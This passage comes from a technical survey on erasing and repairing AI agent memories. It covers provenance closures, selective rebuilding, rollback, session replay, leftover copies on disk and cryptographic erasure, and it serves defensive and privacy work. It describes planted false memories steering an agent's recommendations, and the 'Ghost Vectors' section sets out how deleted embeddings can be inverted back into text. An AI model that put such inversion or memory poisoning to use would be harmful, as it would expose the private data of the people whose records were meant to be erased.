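Ameur and colleagues call *f* the memory's fan-in. They used the larger model to compare two ways of writing memories. One writer read a whole session of conversation at a time, plus three earlier memories, and its average fan-in was 181.5. The other read only four messages at a time and no earlier memories, and its average was 3.8. The table shows the derived memories lost when users delete 1% of the messages, alongside two predictions. The first prediction uses a single round value of *f*, and the second is the researchers' own.

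| Writer | Loss by the formula for one value of *f* | Researchers' prediction | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four messages at a time | 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Whole sessions | 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 83.6% | 77.2% | 73.0% |

For the session writer, the simple formula predicts too large a loss because fan-in varies between memories. The researchers therefore apply the formula to each memory's own fan-in and average the results. If half of the memories had a fan-in of 20 and the other half 340, the average fan-in would still be 180. But 82% of the first half and 3% of the second would survive, so the total loss would be 57%, compared with the 83.6% that the simple formula predicts. In general, a few memories with small fan-in reduce the total loss more than those with very large fan-in increase it, because memories with large fan-in were already nearly certain to be lost.

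The remaining gap between 77.2% and 73.0% may be due to chance. Ameur and colleagues drew only three random sets of messages to delete, and memories that share sources tend to survive or disappear together, so results can vary a lot between draws.

Long chains only partly explain the large fan-in. The researchers used the small model's logs to work out what would have happened if the writer had read the original messages from earlier sessions instead of summaries. This removes the chains, but each memory still has about a hundred sources, and the loss at 1% falls only from 74.8% to 59.7%. The loss depends on how many source messages the writer sees, whether directly or through summaries.

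Fan-in can grow quickly in agents that learn from past cases. If an agent reads four earlier cases for each task, as EHRAgent does, a new case has up to 4 parents, 16 grandparents and 64 great-grandparents, or 84 ancestors in three generations. The actual number is smaller when the agent retrieves the same cases repeatedly, but each of those cases then has a larger closure of derived memories.

Mem0, an existing memory system, by default gives its model the last ten messages whenever the model extracts new memories. Ameur and colleagues added provenance to Mem0 using the sound rule. When they had it forget two of six messages, only 1 of its 11 memories survived. In a longer test with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories survived.

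### The loss in answer quality, and two remedies

To measure how much losing the memories affected the answers, the researchers asked the larger model 1,323 questions about the ten conversations. They scored only questions whose evidence had not been deleted, so a perfect system would have lost no points. The agent could consult its derived memories but not the original messages. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

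| Writer | Nothing deleted | 1% deleted | 1% deleted, then rebuilt | 10% deleted | 10% deleted, then rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four messages at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

With the session writer, deleting 1% of the messages cut the score in half, and deleting 10% left the agent with no derived memories. The damage is smaller when the agent can also search the surviving original messages. In the small model's run, the share of questions for which a search found something from the right session fell from 63.2% to 18.9% with derived memories alone, but from 79.5% to 70.2% with the originals included.

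One remedy is to write memories from short stretches of conversation. This kept nearly all the memories at 1%, and the answers were better even before any deletion. With the small model, windows of two or four messages scored about 24, against 18 for windows of 16 messages and 13 for whole sessions. The researchers suggest that a small model leaves out less when it has less to summarise. Short windows require more calls to the model (214 instead of 38 in the two conversations where the researchers counted them), though each call is shorter.

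Short windows also make it more important to delete the closure. The larger model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word into its memories when it read four messages at a time, and 60 when it read whole sessions. An operator who switched to short windows and deleted only the original messages would leave more secrets in the agent's memory.

The remedy also may not suit every kind of memory. The test questions were about facts from personal conversations, and four messages are usually enough to hold such a fact, but not a lesson such as R, which draws on many tasks. A summary of 20 cases from separate sources would have a fan-in of at least 20, and if users deleted 1% of the sources, about 18% of such summaries would disappear.

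The other remedy is re-derivation, in which the same model writes the lost memories again from what survives. This restored the session writer's original score, even after 10% of the messages were deleted. After a 1% deletion, the model had to summarise 169 of the 272 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With short windows, it had to redo only 57 brief calls. The guarantee still holds, because the model writes the new memories without seeing anything from the closure. When rebuilding everything would take too much computation, the operator has to choose which memories to rebuild first.

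The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A stronger model might copy more or fewer secrets, which would change how much an operator leaves exposed by deleting only the message. A stronger model would not change the survival law, which depends on what the writer read, not on what it wrote.

Case 212 is a bad example and contains no secret, so the shop can use the six records in its closure as a review list. It would delete cases 305 and 318 if they repeat the mistake, and it could keep case 340 once someone has checked it against the refund policy. If the customer in case 212 had instead asked the shop to erase a home address, a reviewer could easily miss an indirect reference to it in S or R. It would then be safer to remove all six records and rebuild what the shop still needs.

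## Withdrawing, rebuilding and replaying

If the shop simply deleted all six records in the closure of case 212, the agent would also lose anything useful that S and R draw from 19 other cases. Zhao and colleagues designed MemoRepair, published in May 2026, to recover such material safely. It bars the whole closure from retrieval, rebuilds what it can from clean sources, tests the results, and returns to service only the records that pass.

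### Withdrawal before repair

Withdrawal has to come first because repair takes time, and the agent keeps serving customers in the meantime. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues skipped the withdrawal. The repair took about half as long, but the agent could still retrieve every outdated record until the repair finished. An agent that reads a bad record during the repair can also write new memories from it, so the closure may grow while the software is still repairing it.

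MemoRepair then determines which records it may use for rebuilding. If a record was deleted, only records outside its closure qualify. If the record was corrected, the corrected version qualifies too. If a tool has changed, MemoRepair rebuilds the affected records to fit the new version.

A program can recompute a cached result by repeating the same steps, but a language model has to write a summary or a skill again. The model would first summarise the 19 other cases to make a new S, then write a new R from it. A record stays withdrawn if too little material survives to rebuild it, or if it needs another record that the software can't rebuild.

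Build systems, which recompile whatever depends on a changed file, follow a similar procedure. *MemShift* (2026) observes that they benefit from it because their rebuilds are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. A language model may write a different summary each time, and may introduce a new mistake. MemoRepair therefore checks that a rewritten record has the right format and doesn't make the agent worse at known tasks. The format check alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and the task check alone 29.8%. The full set of checks reduced the rate to zero, though Zhao and colleagues caution that a record can pass every test and still be wrong in situations the tests don't cover. The shop could test a new R by giving the agent 20 old refund requests with known right answers and a dummy payment system.

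### Choosing what to rebuild

Every rebuilt record takes computation, and some are not worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate *i* a value *w* and a cost *c*, and chooses the set of records that maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) · xᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the software rebuilds the record and 0 if it leaves it withdrawn. The setting λ determines how much value a record must offer per unit of cost. The software can choose a record only if it also chooses every withdrawn record that the rebuild needs.

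The table applies this to part of the refund example. The values and costs are invented, and λ = 0.3, as in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments. Re-running case 305 means handling that customer's request again without any of the withdrawn records in the prompt.

| Record | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary S | 1 | 4 | −0.2 | Nothing withdrawn |
| Rule R | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | S |
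| Case 305 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.4 | Nothing withdrawn |

MemoRepair rebuilds both S and R because together they score 1.2. A program that scored each record separately would reject S and then be unable to rebuild R. Case 305 scores −0.4 and no other record here depends on it, so it stays withdrawn. S and R together are worth rebuilding at any λ below 0.5, while case 305 would be worth re-running only if λ were below about 0.17.

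With three records, a program could try all eight combinations, but the number doubles with every record added. MemoRepair avoids this by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which has fast exact solution methods. It builds a network with a start, an end and one point for each record. A link runs from the start to each record with a positive score, and from each record with a negative score to the end. Each of these links has a capacity equal to the size of the record's score. A link of unlimited capacity runs from each record to every record it needs.

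A cut divides the points into a start side and an end side, and its size is the total capacity of the links that cross from the start side to the end side. The software rebuilds the records on the start side. If R is on the end side, the cut includes the 1.4 of value lost by not rebuilding it. If S is on the start side, the cut includes its net cost of 0.2. R cannot be on the start side without S, because the cut would then include a link of unlimited capacity. Leaving everything withdrawn gives a cut of 1.4, rebuilding R and S gives 0.2, and rebuilding all three gives 0.6. Subtracting the smallest cut, 0.2, from the total positive score of 1.4 gives the pair's score of 1.2.

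This method does not apply if the operator sets a fixed spending limit instead of a λ, because the choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve exactly. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because beyond it each extra unit of spending recovered only a seventh to a quarter as much. They leave open how an operator should assign the values and costs.

*When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) adapts the selection method for an agent that reads hospital records. This version gives a record higher priority for rebuilding if other records depend on it, and lower priority if rebuilding it takes a longer prompt. With λ = 0.3, the program made the same choices in every trial as a simpler one that rebuilds every affected record. With λ = 10, it left the overall summary withdrawn, which saved one model call per repair. Chu's closures were short chains, which left little room for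 the choices to differ. The selection should matter more in large closures with many rarely used records that take long prompts to rebuild.

### How much memory comes back

MemoRepair left none of the affected records in service, whereas the six existing systems described earlier left most of them available to the agent. It achieved this because it withdraws the entire closure first and the experiment supplied complete provenance. A program that only deleted the closure would also leave none in service. When provenance links are missing, MemoRepair does leave affected records in service, as the test with 1% of the links missing showed.

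Existing systems have difficulty finding the dependent records. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) scored this ability from 0 to 100, penalising both missed records and wrongly invalidated ones. Mem0 scored 65.1 for memories one step from the change, 47.2 at two steps and 30.8 at three or more. Adding a procedure that follows dependencies raised these scores to 73.4, 62.1 and 51.0, but the results still fall far short of the complete list that MemoRepair needs.

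The table shows how much MemoRepair rebuilt in Zhao and colleagues' two benchmarks, compared with a program that attempts every possible repair. The percentages exclude records that the software marked for permanent removal.

| Benchmark | Event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt by full repair | Cost (full repair = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
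| ToolBench | Tool change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | Tool change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

MemoRepair recovered 91% to 94% as many records as full repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But full repair always recovered less than half of the records. After a deletion in MemoryArena, about 95% stayed withdrawn, mostly because rebuilding them required the deleted record. Ameur and colleagues had much better results rebuilding summaries of conversations, because each summary had many other messages to draw on. An operator can expect S, which has 19 other sources, to come back in a useful form, but a record made from a single deleted source probably won't.

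Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, and MemoRepair comes within 0.08 points of full repair on it. They calculate the score from the number of missing and outdated records each task uses, so it doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks.

Chu tested whether an agent could list patients' current medications after one medication order changed in each of 13 patients' records. When the software withdrew the affected memories without rebuilding them, the agent never gave the new dose. When the software rebuilt them, the agent gave the new dose for eight or nine patients with either of two small language models. In every case it missed, the new dose was in the rebuilt memories in its prompt, but the agent failed to use it. When the agent had no memory and read the current documents instead, it gave the new dose for all 13 patients. However, it left out other medications more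 often than it did with rebuilt memories, and the number of fully correct lists did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Rebuilding only the affected memories took a tenth to a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as rebuilding all of them. But on a separate set of short records, writing, repairing and using memory together still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory took fewer tokens than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but re-reading only the relevant documents always took the fewest. So if R merely restates the official refund policy, the shop should leave R withdrawn and put the policy in the prompt.

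### Keeping records with independent support

Withdrawing the whole closure can remove records that were right for other reasons. For example, the agent may have decided case 340 by following the official refund policy. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called dependency-guided rollback, which checks for such independent support before discarding anything.

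The method starts from a failed task and a list of memories that someone has already found to be faulty. It requires a log of the memories the agent read and of its claims, plans, tool calls and answers. The method uses this log to trace everything that depends directly or indirectly on the faulty memories. It keeps an affected claim, plan or answer if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected. The user's request doesn't count as a source here, because it prompts the work without confirming the result. The method then deletes the faulty memories and re-runs the unsupported steps that could have influenced the final answer.

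Re-running a step sometimes means using a tool again. In one test, a planted memory led the agent to believe that one store charged $88.67 for a product, so the agent recommended a second store, which charged $66.95. Deleting the memory would not have corrected the comparison the agent had already made. The method repeated the price search, which returned a price of $63.99 for the first store, and changed the recommendation. All the other repair methods in the study failed this test.

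Case 340 would pass the support check because the refund policy lies outside the closure. But one supporting source may cover only part of a decision. In Wang and colleagues' example, a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, and the method keeps the plan even if its one sound source supports only the destination. Similarly, the refund policy might justify the amount refunded in case 340, while R led the agent to skip the date check.

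This leniency could leave much of the shop's problem in place. The method would keep S because it has 19 other sources. It would probably keep R too, because R's sources lead back through S to the same 19 cases. Even an unsupported memory stays active unless it repeats a specific detail from a faulty one, such as a number, a date or an order status. A general rule about paying refunds might contain no such detail. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the method classified 141 of 143 derived memories as supported and quarantined none of them.

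*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: whether the model would still have produced the item from the surviving evidence. The shop could test this by re-running case 340 several times with the policy in the prompt but without R. If the agent nearly always makes the same decision, the shop has good reason to keep the case. Re-running takes several model calls per record, so it makes most sense for records that would be hard to replace.

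Neither standard is enough when someone wants private data erased, because a memory with good independent support can still contain a detail from the deleted record. The software has to withdraw such a memory and rebuild it from clean sources.

### Recovery now and failure later

Wang and colleagues tested dependency-guided rollback on 150 constructed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They compared it with a method in which a language model judge reads the failed task and plans the repair. They measured *recovery* as the share of tasks for which the repaired agent gave the right answer. To measure *recurrence*, they loaded the repaired memory store from each recovered task into a fresh agent and repeated the last request.

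With GPT-4o, rollback recovered 85.3% of the tasks and the judge recovered 77.3%. But the failure recurred in 26.6% of the tasks that rollback had recovered, compared with 12.1% of those the judge had recovered. The table also gives a rough estimate of how often each method gave the right answer both times, calculated by multiplying the recovery rate by the share of recovered tasks in which the failure did not recur.

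| Model | Repair method | Recovery | Recurrence | Right both times | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | Rollback, replaying nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Rollback | 73.3% | 9.1% | 67% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Judge | 74.0% | 10.8% | 66% | 8.4 |
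| Qwen3.6-27B | Rollback | 66.0% | 6.1% | 62% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Judge | 61.3% | 19.6% | 49% | 6.4 |

On GPT-4o, rollback's advantage disappears when the same request is repeated. On the other two models, rollback did about as well as the judge or better, so rollback does not always lead to high recurrence. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

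Outdated memories caused most of the recurrence on GPT-4o. Rollback recovered 94.1% of tasks with outdated memories, but 78.1% of those recovered tasks failed the second time. None of the recovered tasks with planted memories did. The tasks with outdated memories may have failed again because the method corrected the answer without restoring the up-to-date record to the store. The recurrence measure counts both missing facts and the return of wrong ones as failures.

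Replaying nearly every step reduced recurrence to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The extra computation is probably worthwhile for a refund agent, which handles similar requests every day, but the repair with fewer calls may be enough for a task that nobody will repeat.

In a second experiment, the researchers adapted 50 tasks from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, and planted two to four false memories in most of them. Rollback recovered 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best method and 26.0% for the judge. The failure recurred in 5.9% of the tasks that rollback recovered. Rollback had a list of the faulty memories in both experiments, so the results don't show how well it would work after an incomplete investigation.

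### Irreversible actions

None of these repairs returns the $480. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, the agent or its operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

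The refund doesn't meet two of these conditions, because the customer has received the money and the shop can't take it back without the customer's cooperation. The shop can ask for repayment, which would compensate for the mistake without undoing it. Disclosure is even harder to undo. If the agent emails a home address to the wrong person, deleting the email doesn't make that person forget the address.

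Developers may find it hard to tell which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools and put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant, the new ratings matched the originals for only 75 tools, and 67 tools were rated less reversible than before.

Restoring the whole memory store from a snapshot also erases legitimate work done since the snapshot, though it might seem simpler than repairing a closure. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with files and databases. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but destroyed the other person's row. If the shop restored its store to the day before case 212, it would lose every sound case recorded since then.

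Replaying work can also repeat its effects. In *ACRFence* (2026), an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint repeated a completed action in all ten trials, while an agent that wasn't restored never did. Any re-run of case 305 should therefore use a dummy payment system.

It is safer to check an agent's memories before it acts on them. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that treats each new memory as a draft until it passes checks on its evidence, dates, sources and conflicts with other memories. The system blocks irreversible actions while certain drafts, including the agent's own, are pending. In the paper's example, an agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund, but it can't issue the refund until the note passes the checks or the agent withdraws it.

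If an accepted memory later proves wrong, MemTX follows the memory's recorded provenance and handles each item it finds by type. It revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries so that a model can rebuild them, and marks reversible actions for compensation. It logs irreversible actions as effects it could not contain.

MemTX would probably not have prevented the refund in case 212. Its evidence check accepts a note if the agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, and an agent that never thought to check the purchase date could easily be that confident. MemTX is better suited to catching unfinished notes, contradictions and beliefs that someone has already withdrawn.

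Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods on 24 simulated refund episodes with each of five language models. Only MemTX avoided all harmful refunds on every model. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, another method that had performed about as well as MemTX on the main test caused harm in a quarter of the episodes. The researchers also used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system, with four records and three simultaneous transactions. It found no violations of the system's rules, but the testing exposed an earlier bug that had left some derived records unrepaired. The researchers fixed the bug.

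Those checks don't cover provenance that nobody recorded. In a harder set of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, and all nine methods failed every such case on every model. In another group of cases, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated memory, but on three of the models the agent tried again and MemTX accepted the memory because the second attempt no longer counted as late. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that MemTX only logs that compensation is needed and doesn't carry it out. It labels each tool permanently as reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be reversible until the bank settles it.

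### Repairing a session that is still running

The shop may withdraw case 212 while an agent is in the middle of a task. If the agent has already read the case, the software also has to clean the session, which Yao and colleagues call *execution-state unlearning*. This succeeds if the session ends up in the same state as the session of the twin that never received the case.

Suppose that a session has *T* steps and the item first appears at step τ. The agent and its twin are identical up to step τ − 1, so the software can reuse everything up to that point. From step τ on, the model worked with the item in view. Without a way to trace its influence word by word, nobody can be sure that any later state is clean. The software therefore restores the state at step τ − 1, removes the item from the next input and replays the rest, which takes

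T − τ + 1 steps.

The software has to replay six steps if the agent read case 212 at step 15 of a 20-step session, and all 20 if the agent read it at step 1. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any exact method that can only reuse saved states or run the agent forward needs at least this many steps.

They compared this procedure with simpler ones in 280 sessions from three benchmarks. Deleting the item from the memory store did not affect the running session, and the agent still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of cases. Telling the agent to forget the item made it reveal the information less often on ordinary requests. But in a closer test of 30 sessions from each benchmark, every agent revealed the information in response to at least one of six probing questions.

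Deleting the original text but keeping the summaries and plans made from it also left its influence in place. In another test, users withdrew an earlier request to avoid a service provider. The agent never mentioned the request but still avoided that provider 80% of the time, compared with 32% for the twin. Cutting only the item's section out of the model's cache still left leaks in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had computed the neighbouring sections while reading the item. This cut also made the agent's tool use differ more from the twin's than doing nothing did.

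Replay and a complete restart produced identical text in all 450 comparisons when both used the same random choices. On average, replay recomputed 133 tokens, while a complete restart recomputed 1,235. Most of that saving came from reusing the unchanged beginning of the session, which ordinary caching can also do. A restart with such a cache recomputed 202 tokens. Replay saved the rest by not recomputing later steps unrelated to the deleted item, which made up half of the later steps in these sessions. All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

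The guarantee doesn't hold if, since reading the item, the agent has taken an irreversible action, such as paying a refund, or the customer has replied to the agent's actions. In a short support chat, the shop could correct the payment separately and start a new session with the repaired memory. Replay is more useful for an agent that has been working for days, mainly from documents and tool results that the software can supply again.

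## Erasing copies in databases, indexes and backups

Rebuilding a closure and replaying a session change what the agent reads, but they leave the old text on disk. That hardly matters for a mistake such as case 212, but a thief who copies the shop's disks could read a customer's home address, or a dangerous record such as working attack code, without going through the agent. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, a security guide, recommends purging or encrypting stored memory to protect private data and prevent the reuse of dangerous queries.

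SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories* describes separate operations for retiring a memory, so that the agent stops using it, and erasing its content. A request to forget made in ordinary language only retires the memory, which SurrealDB keeps in storage for later audits. Supermemory's DELETE command, described in *Forget a memory*, marks a memory as forgotten without permanently deleting it. Both are soft deletion, in which searches skip a record but its data stay on disk.

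### Where copies survive

A deleted record can survive in unused database pages, the search index, history tables and backups. SQLite, a small database that many programs use to store data, marks a deleted record's space as free without overwriting it, so the text stays in the unused pages until new data happen to replace it. The application's logs may also hold every prompt that included the record. If the shop rents its language model, the company that runs the model may have logged those prompts too.

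Ameur and colleagues looked for such copies in mem0 2.2.1, using its default storage. They sent it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets: a door code, the building manager's name, and a confirmation number from a vet. Mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for memories about each secret and deleted the three they found. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, so a test that only questioned the agent would have found nothing wrong. But all three secrets were still on disk, in the history database and in the vector store's own file. In a longer run with 60 messages, after deleting 20 memories, they found six secrets in the history database.

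The software's developer, Mem0, advertises that a deletion request leads to "absolute physical data removal". The test contradicts this for the open-source version, though the company's hosted service may store data differently. Elsewhere, Mem0 warns customers that conversation logs, analytics, uploaded files, backups and training pipelines each need their own deletion procedures.

### Recovering text from deleted embeddings

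An embedding is a list of numbers that may remain on disk after it is deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone with access to the files could turn deleted embeddings back into text.

Many vector databases use a type of index called HNSW, a network that links each embedding to its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the embeddings most similar to the query. Removing an embedding would break routes that other searches use, so the databases usually leave a deleted embedding in the network and filter it out of the results.

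The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 of them with its ordinary delete command. Looking up a deleted record returned nothing, but the database's folder stayed the same size. They read the index file directly and recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged. FAISS, a search library, offers no way to delete from the type of index they tested. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but those files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the embeddings remained.

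To reconstruct the text, the researchers used Vec2Text, a model that guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original text's embedding. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

| Deleted records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia texts | 0.207 | (not counted) |
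| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| Invented clinical notes | 0.085 | 49.9% of patients' surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates |
| Simulated patient histories | 0.290 | All ages and genders |
| Real intensive-care notes | 0.005 | (not counted) |
| Texts with OpenAI embeddings | 0.020 | (not counted) |

The ROUGE-L scores are low, and part of each score comes from words that any fluent text would share with the original. When the researchers added so much noise to the Wikipedia embeddings that nothing of the original remained, the reconstructions still scored 0.073. The score of 0.085 for the invented clinical notes is therefore weak evidence that Vec2Text recovered their wording. The surnames are better evidence of a leak, because about half of the reconstructions from the deleted notes contained a correct surname, while none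 of those from 200 random vectors did.

Some of these details might have come from similar records still in the database. To check, the researchers picked the 50 deleted records with the most distinctive names and places, and recovered identifying details from nine of them.

Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. They used three other embedding models to measure how closely the reconstructions resembled the originals, but all of those reconstructions came from embeddings that suited Vec2Text. When they tried OpenAI's embeddings, which didn't suit it, the score fell to 0.020.

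However, an attacker can keep the files and wait for a better method. Further training on medical text raised the score for the intensive-care notes to 0.232 on the records the researchers kept for that test. At 31 milliseconds per record, one graphics processor could work through a million deleted records in under nine hours. An operator who has to erase an address should therefore treat its embedding as another copy.

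### Destroying a key instead of the data

An operator can't easily overwrite a record in every old backup, and may not know where all the backups are. Cryptographic erasure avoids the need to find them. The software encrypts the record before storing it and keeps the key elsewhere, so destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises the technique as a way to sanitise storage media. The draft of its current standard, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The final version (NIST, 2025), released that September, added guidance on destroying keys and on when an organisation can rely on keys that someone else manages.

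The simplest design gives each record its own encryption key. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead use one key per user for each period, which they call an epoch. When a user asks for a deletion, their software encrypts the affected embeddings, discards the key and starts a new epoch. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from the encrypted versions. The encrypted embeddings remained in the index as noise, and searches then found 90.4% of the correct top ten results.

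They report that rebuilding the whole index gives no protection, because an attacker might have copied the files before the rebuild. The same copy would also defeat their own method, which encrypts the embeddings only at deletion, and they acknowledge that embeddings extracted earlier stay readable. To protect old backups, the software has to encrypt each record before first writing it to disk.

Separate keys also leave derived memories such as the summary S readable. Ameur and colleagues designed Linera to solve this by making each derived memory's key depend on its parents' keys.

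Linera computes the keys of all the sources from a master secret. The keys are the leaves of a tree of secret numbers, with the master secret at the top. A one-way function computes the two numbers below each point from the number at that point. Anyone who has the master secret can compute every key, but nobody can work upwards from a key.

Suppose the tree has eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, and the operator wants to destroy leaf 3. The software discards the top number and keeps three others: the one above leaves 4 to 7, the one above leaves 0 and 1, and leaf 2 itself. These three can still produce the other seven keys, but not the key at leaf 3. Cryptographers call this a puncture. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so each puncture adds at most 32 numbers to the secret the software must store.

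Let F(K, o) be the leaf that the master secret K produces for an object *o*. The keys are then

key(o) = F(K, o), if o is a source;

key(o) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), F(K, o)), if o has the parents p₁, …, pₘ,

where H is another one-way function. If case 212 is a source, computing the key to S requires the keys to all 20 cases behind it, including case 212. The key to the rule R requires the key to S, and the key to case 340 requires the key to R. Puncturing the tree at case 212 therefore locks S, R and case 340, along with cases 305 and 318. This works in every backup, and the software doesn't have to find any of the locked records. An operator can also erase R alone, since R's key includes a leaf of its own.

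Linera encrypts its search index in blocks of embeddings, and each block's key depends on the keys of all the records in the block. Before a puncture, the software decrypts the affected blocks to rebuild them without the deleted records. In a test store with a million records, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds. After 100 deletions, the stored secret had grown to 95 kilobytes. Re-encrypting all the records under a fresh master secret took a minute and reduced the stored secret to a single number again.

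### How many planted secrets survived

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on the conversations with planted secrets described earlier. They asked each system to forget the messages containing the secrets, then gave an attacker every file and the system's current keys. The attacker could search for the exact secret in readable records or in the raw contents of the files. It could also try to pick the true sentence from among 99 decoys by comparing each sentence's embedding with those in the index. They also counted a leak if a readable derived memory revealed what the secret was about. The table shows how many secrets leaked in each way from the memory that the small model wrote, and the total for the larger model.

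| Deletion method | Readable records (of 35) | Raw files (of 35) | Embeddings (of 35) | Topic in a derived memory (of 35) | Any way (of 35) | Larger model, any way (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 14 | 35 | 26 | 22 | 35 | 70 |
| One key per record | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| One key per epoch | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

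Encryption with separate keys removed every secret from the raw files, including those in deleted rows on free database pages. This made little difference with the larger model, because it had already copied most of the secrets into its own memories.

The comparison slightly understates how well separate keys can work, because the researchers destroyed only the key to the original message. An operator with a complete provenance graph could find the message and every record derived from it, then destroy all their keys, which should protect the text equally well. Linera's advantage is that nobody can overlook a record at the time of deletion. It still needs complete provenance when the agent writes each memory. Under the sound rule, which counts everything in the prompt as a parent, it also locks many harmless memories.

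### What the attacker can and cannot have

Linera's security proof covers the thief described at the start, who takes all the storage and the current keys after a deletion. It applies even if the thief has also watched the storage the whole time, including backups and logs. An example is a dishonest cloud provider who steals the shop's server after the deletion. The proof holds as long as the encryption is sound.

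However, this works only if the attacker has no old copy of the master secret. If the shop's nightly backup includes the file that holds it, anyone with that backup can decrypt everything the shop has deleted since. The shop therefore has to exclude that file from its ordinary backups, but then losing the only copy would destroy the agent's whole memory. Ameur and colleagues suggest storing the secret in a hardware security module, a device designed to prevent anyone from copying keys out of it.

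Deleting an encryption key can fail in the same way as deleting a record. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that a key deleted from SQLite could still be recovered from the database's free pages. Cryptographic erasure makes the problem much smaller, since the operator has to destroy one short key instead of many scattered copies, but the operator must still overwrite that key properly.

The proof has the limits that apply to any memory store, such as not covering text that someone copied out earlier. It also doesn't cover the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion. If a tool reads memories without going through Linera, the software won't record them as parents of whatever the agent writes next. Linera also leaves the provenance graph and the records' sizes and creation times unencrypted. An attacker could see that the shop deleted a record with five descendants on a certain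 day, and might guess which customer had complained. Ding and colleagues mention that the pattern of deletions can leak information in this way.

### What a deletion receipt proves

A customer who asks a shop to erase an address can't inspect its disks, so some systems issue a receipt for the deletion. The weakest kind is the reply to a delete command. Supermemory's soft deletion returns a field confirming that the memory was forgotten, although it is still in storage. ForgetAgent, a system that P. Singhal described in 2026, deletes a record across several layers of an agent's memory and issues a deletion receipt. Ameur and colleagues object that this kind of deletion requires trusting the store afterwards.

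Chakraborttii and colleagues' software produces a signed receipt. It computes a hash of the user's identifier, the old and new epoch numbers, and the time. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of these values changes, and the software signs it with the organisation's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the organisation signed those values and that nobody has altered them since.

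The researchers overstate the result when they describe it as erasure that others can verify cryptographically. The signature doesn't cover the embeddings, the files or the encryption key, so an organisation could sign the receipt and keep the key. An honest organisation could also be mistaken. If its software deletes the key from SQLite and signs the receipt, the receipt is valid even though the key is still in a free page.

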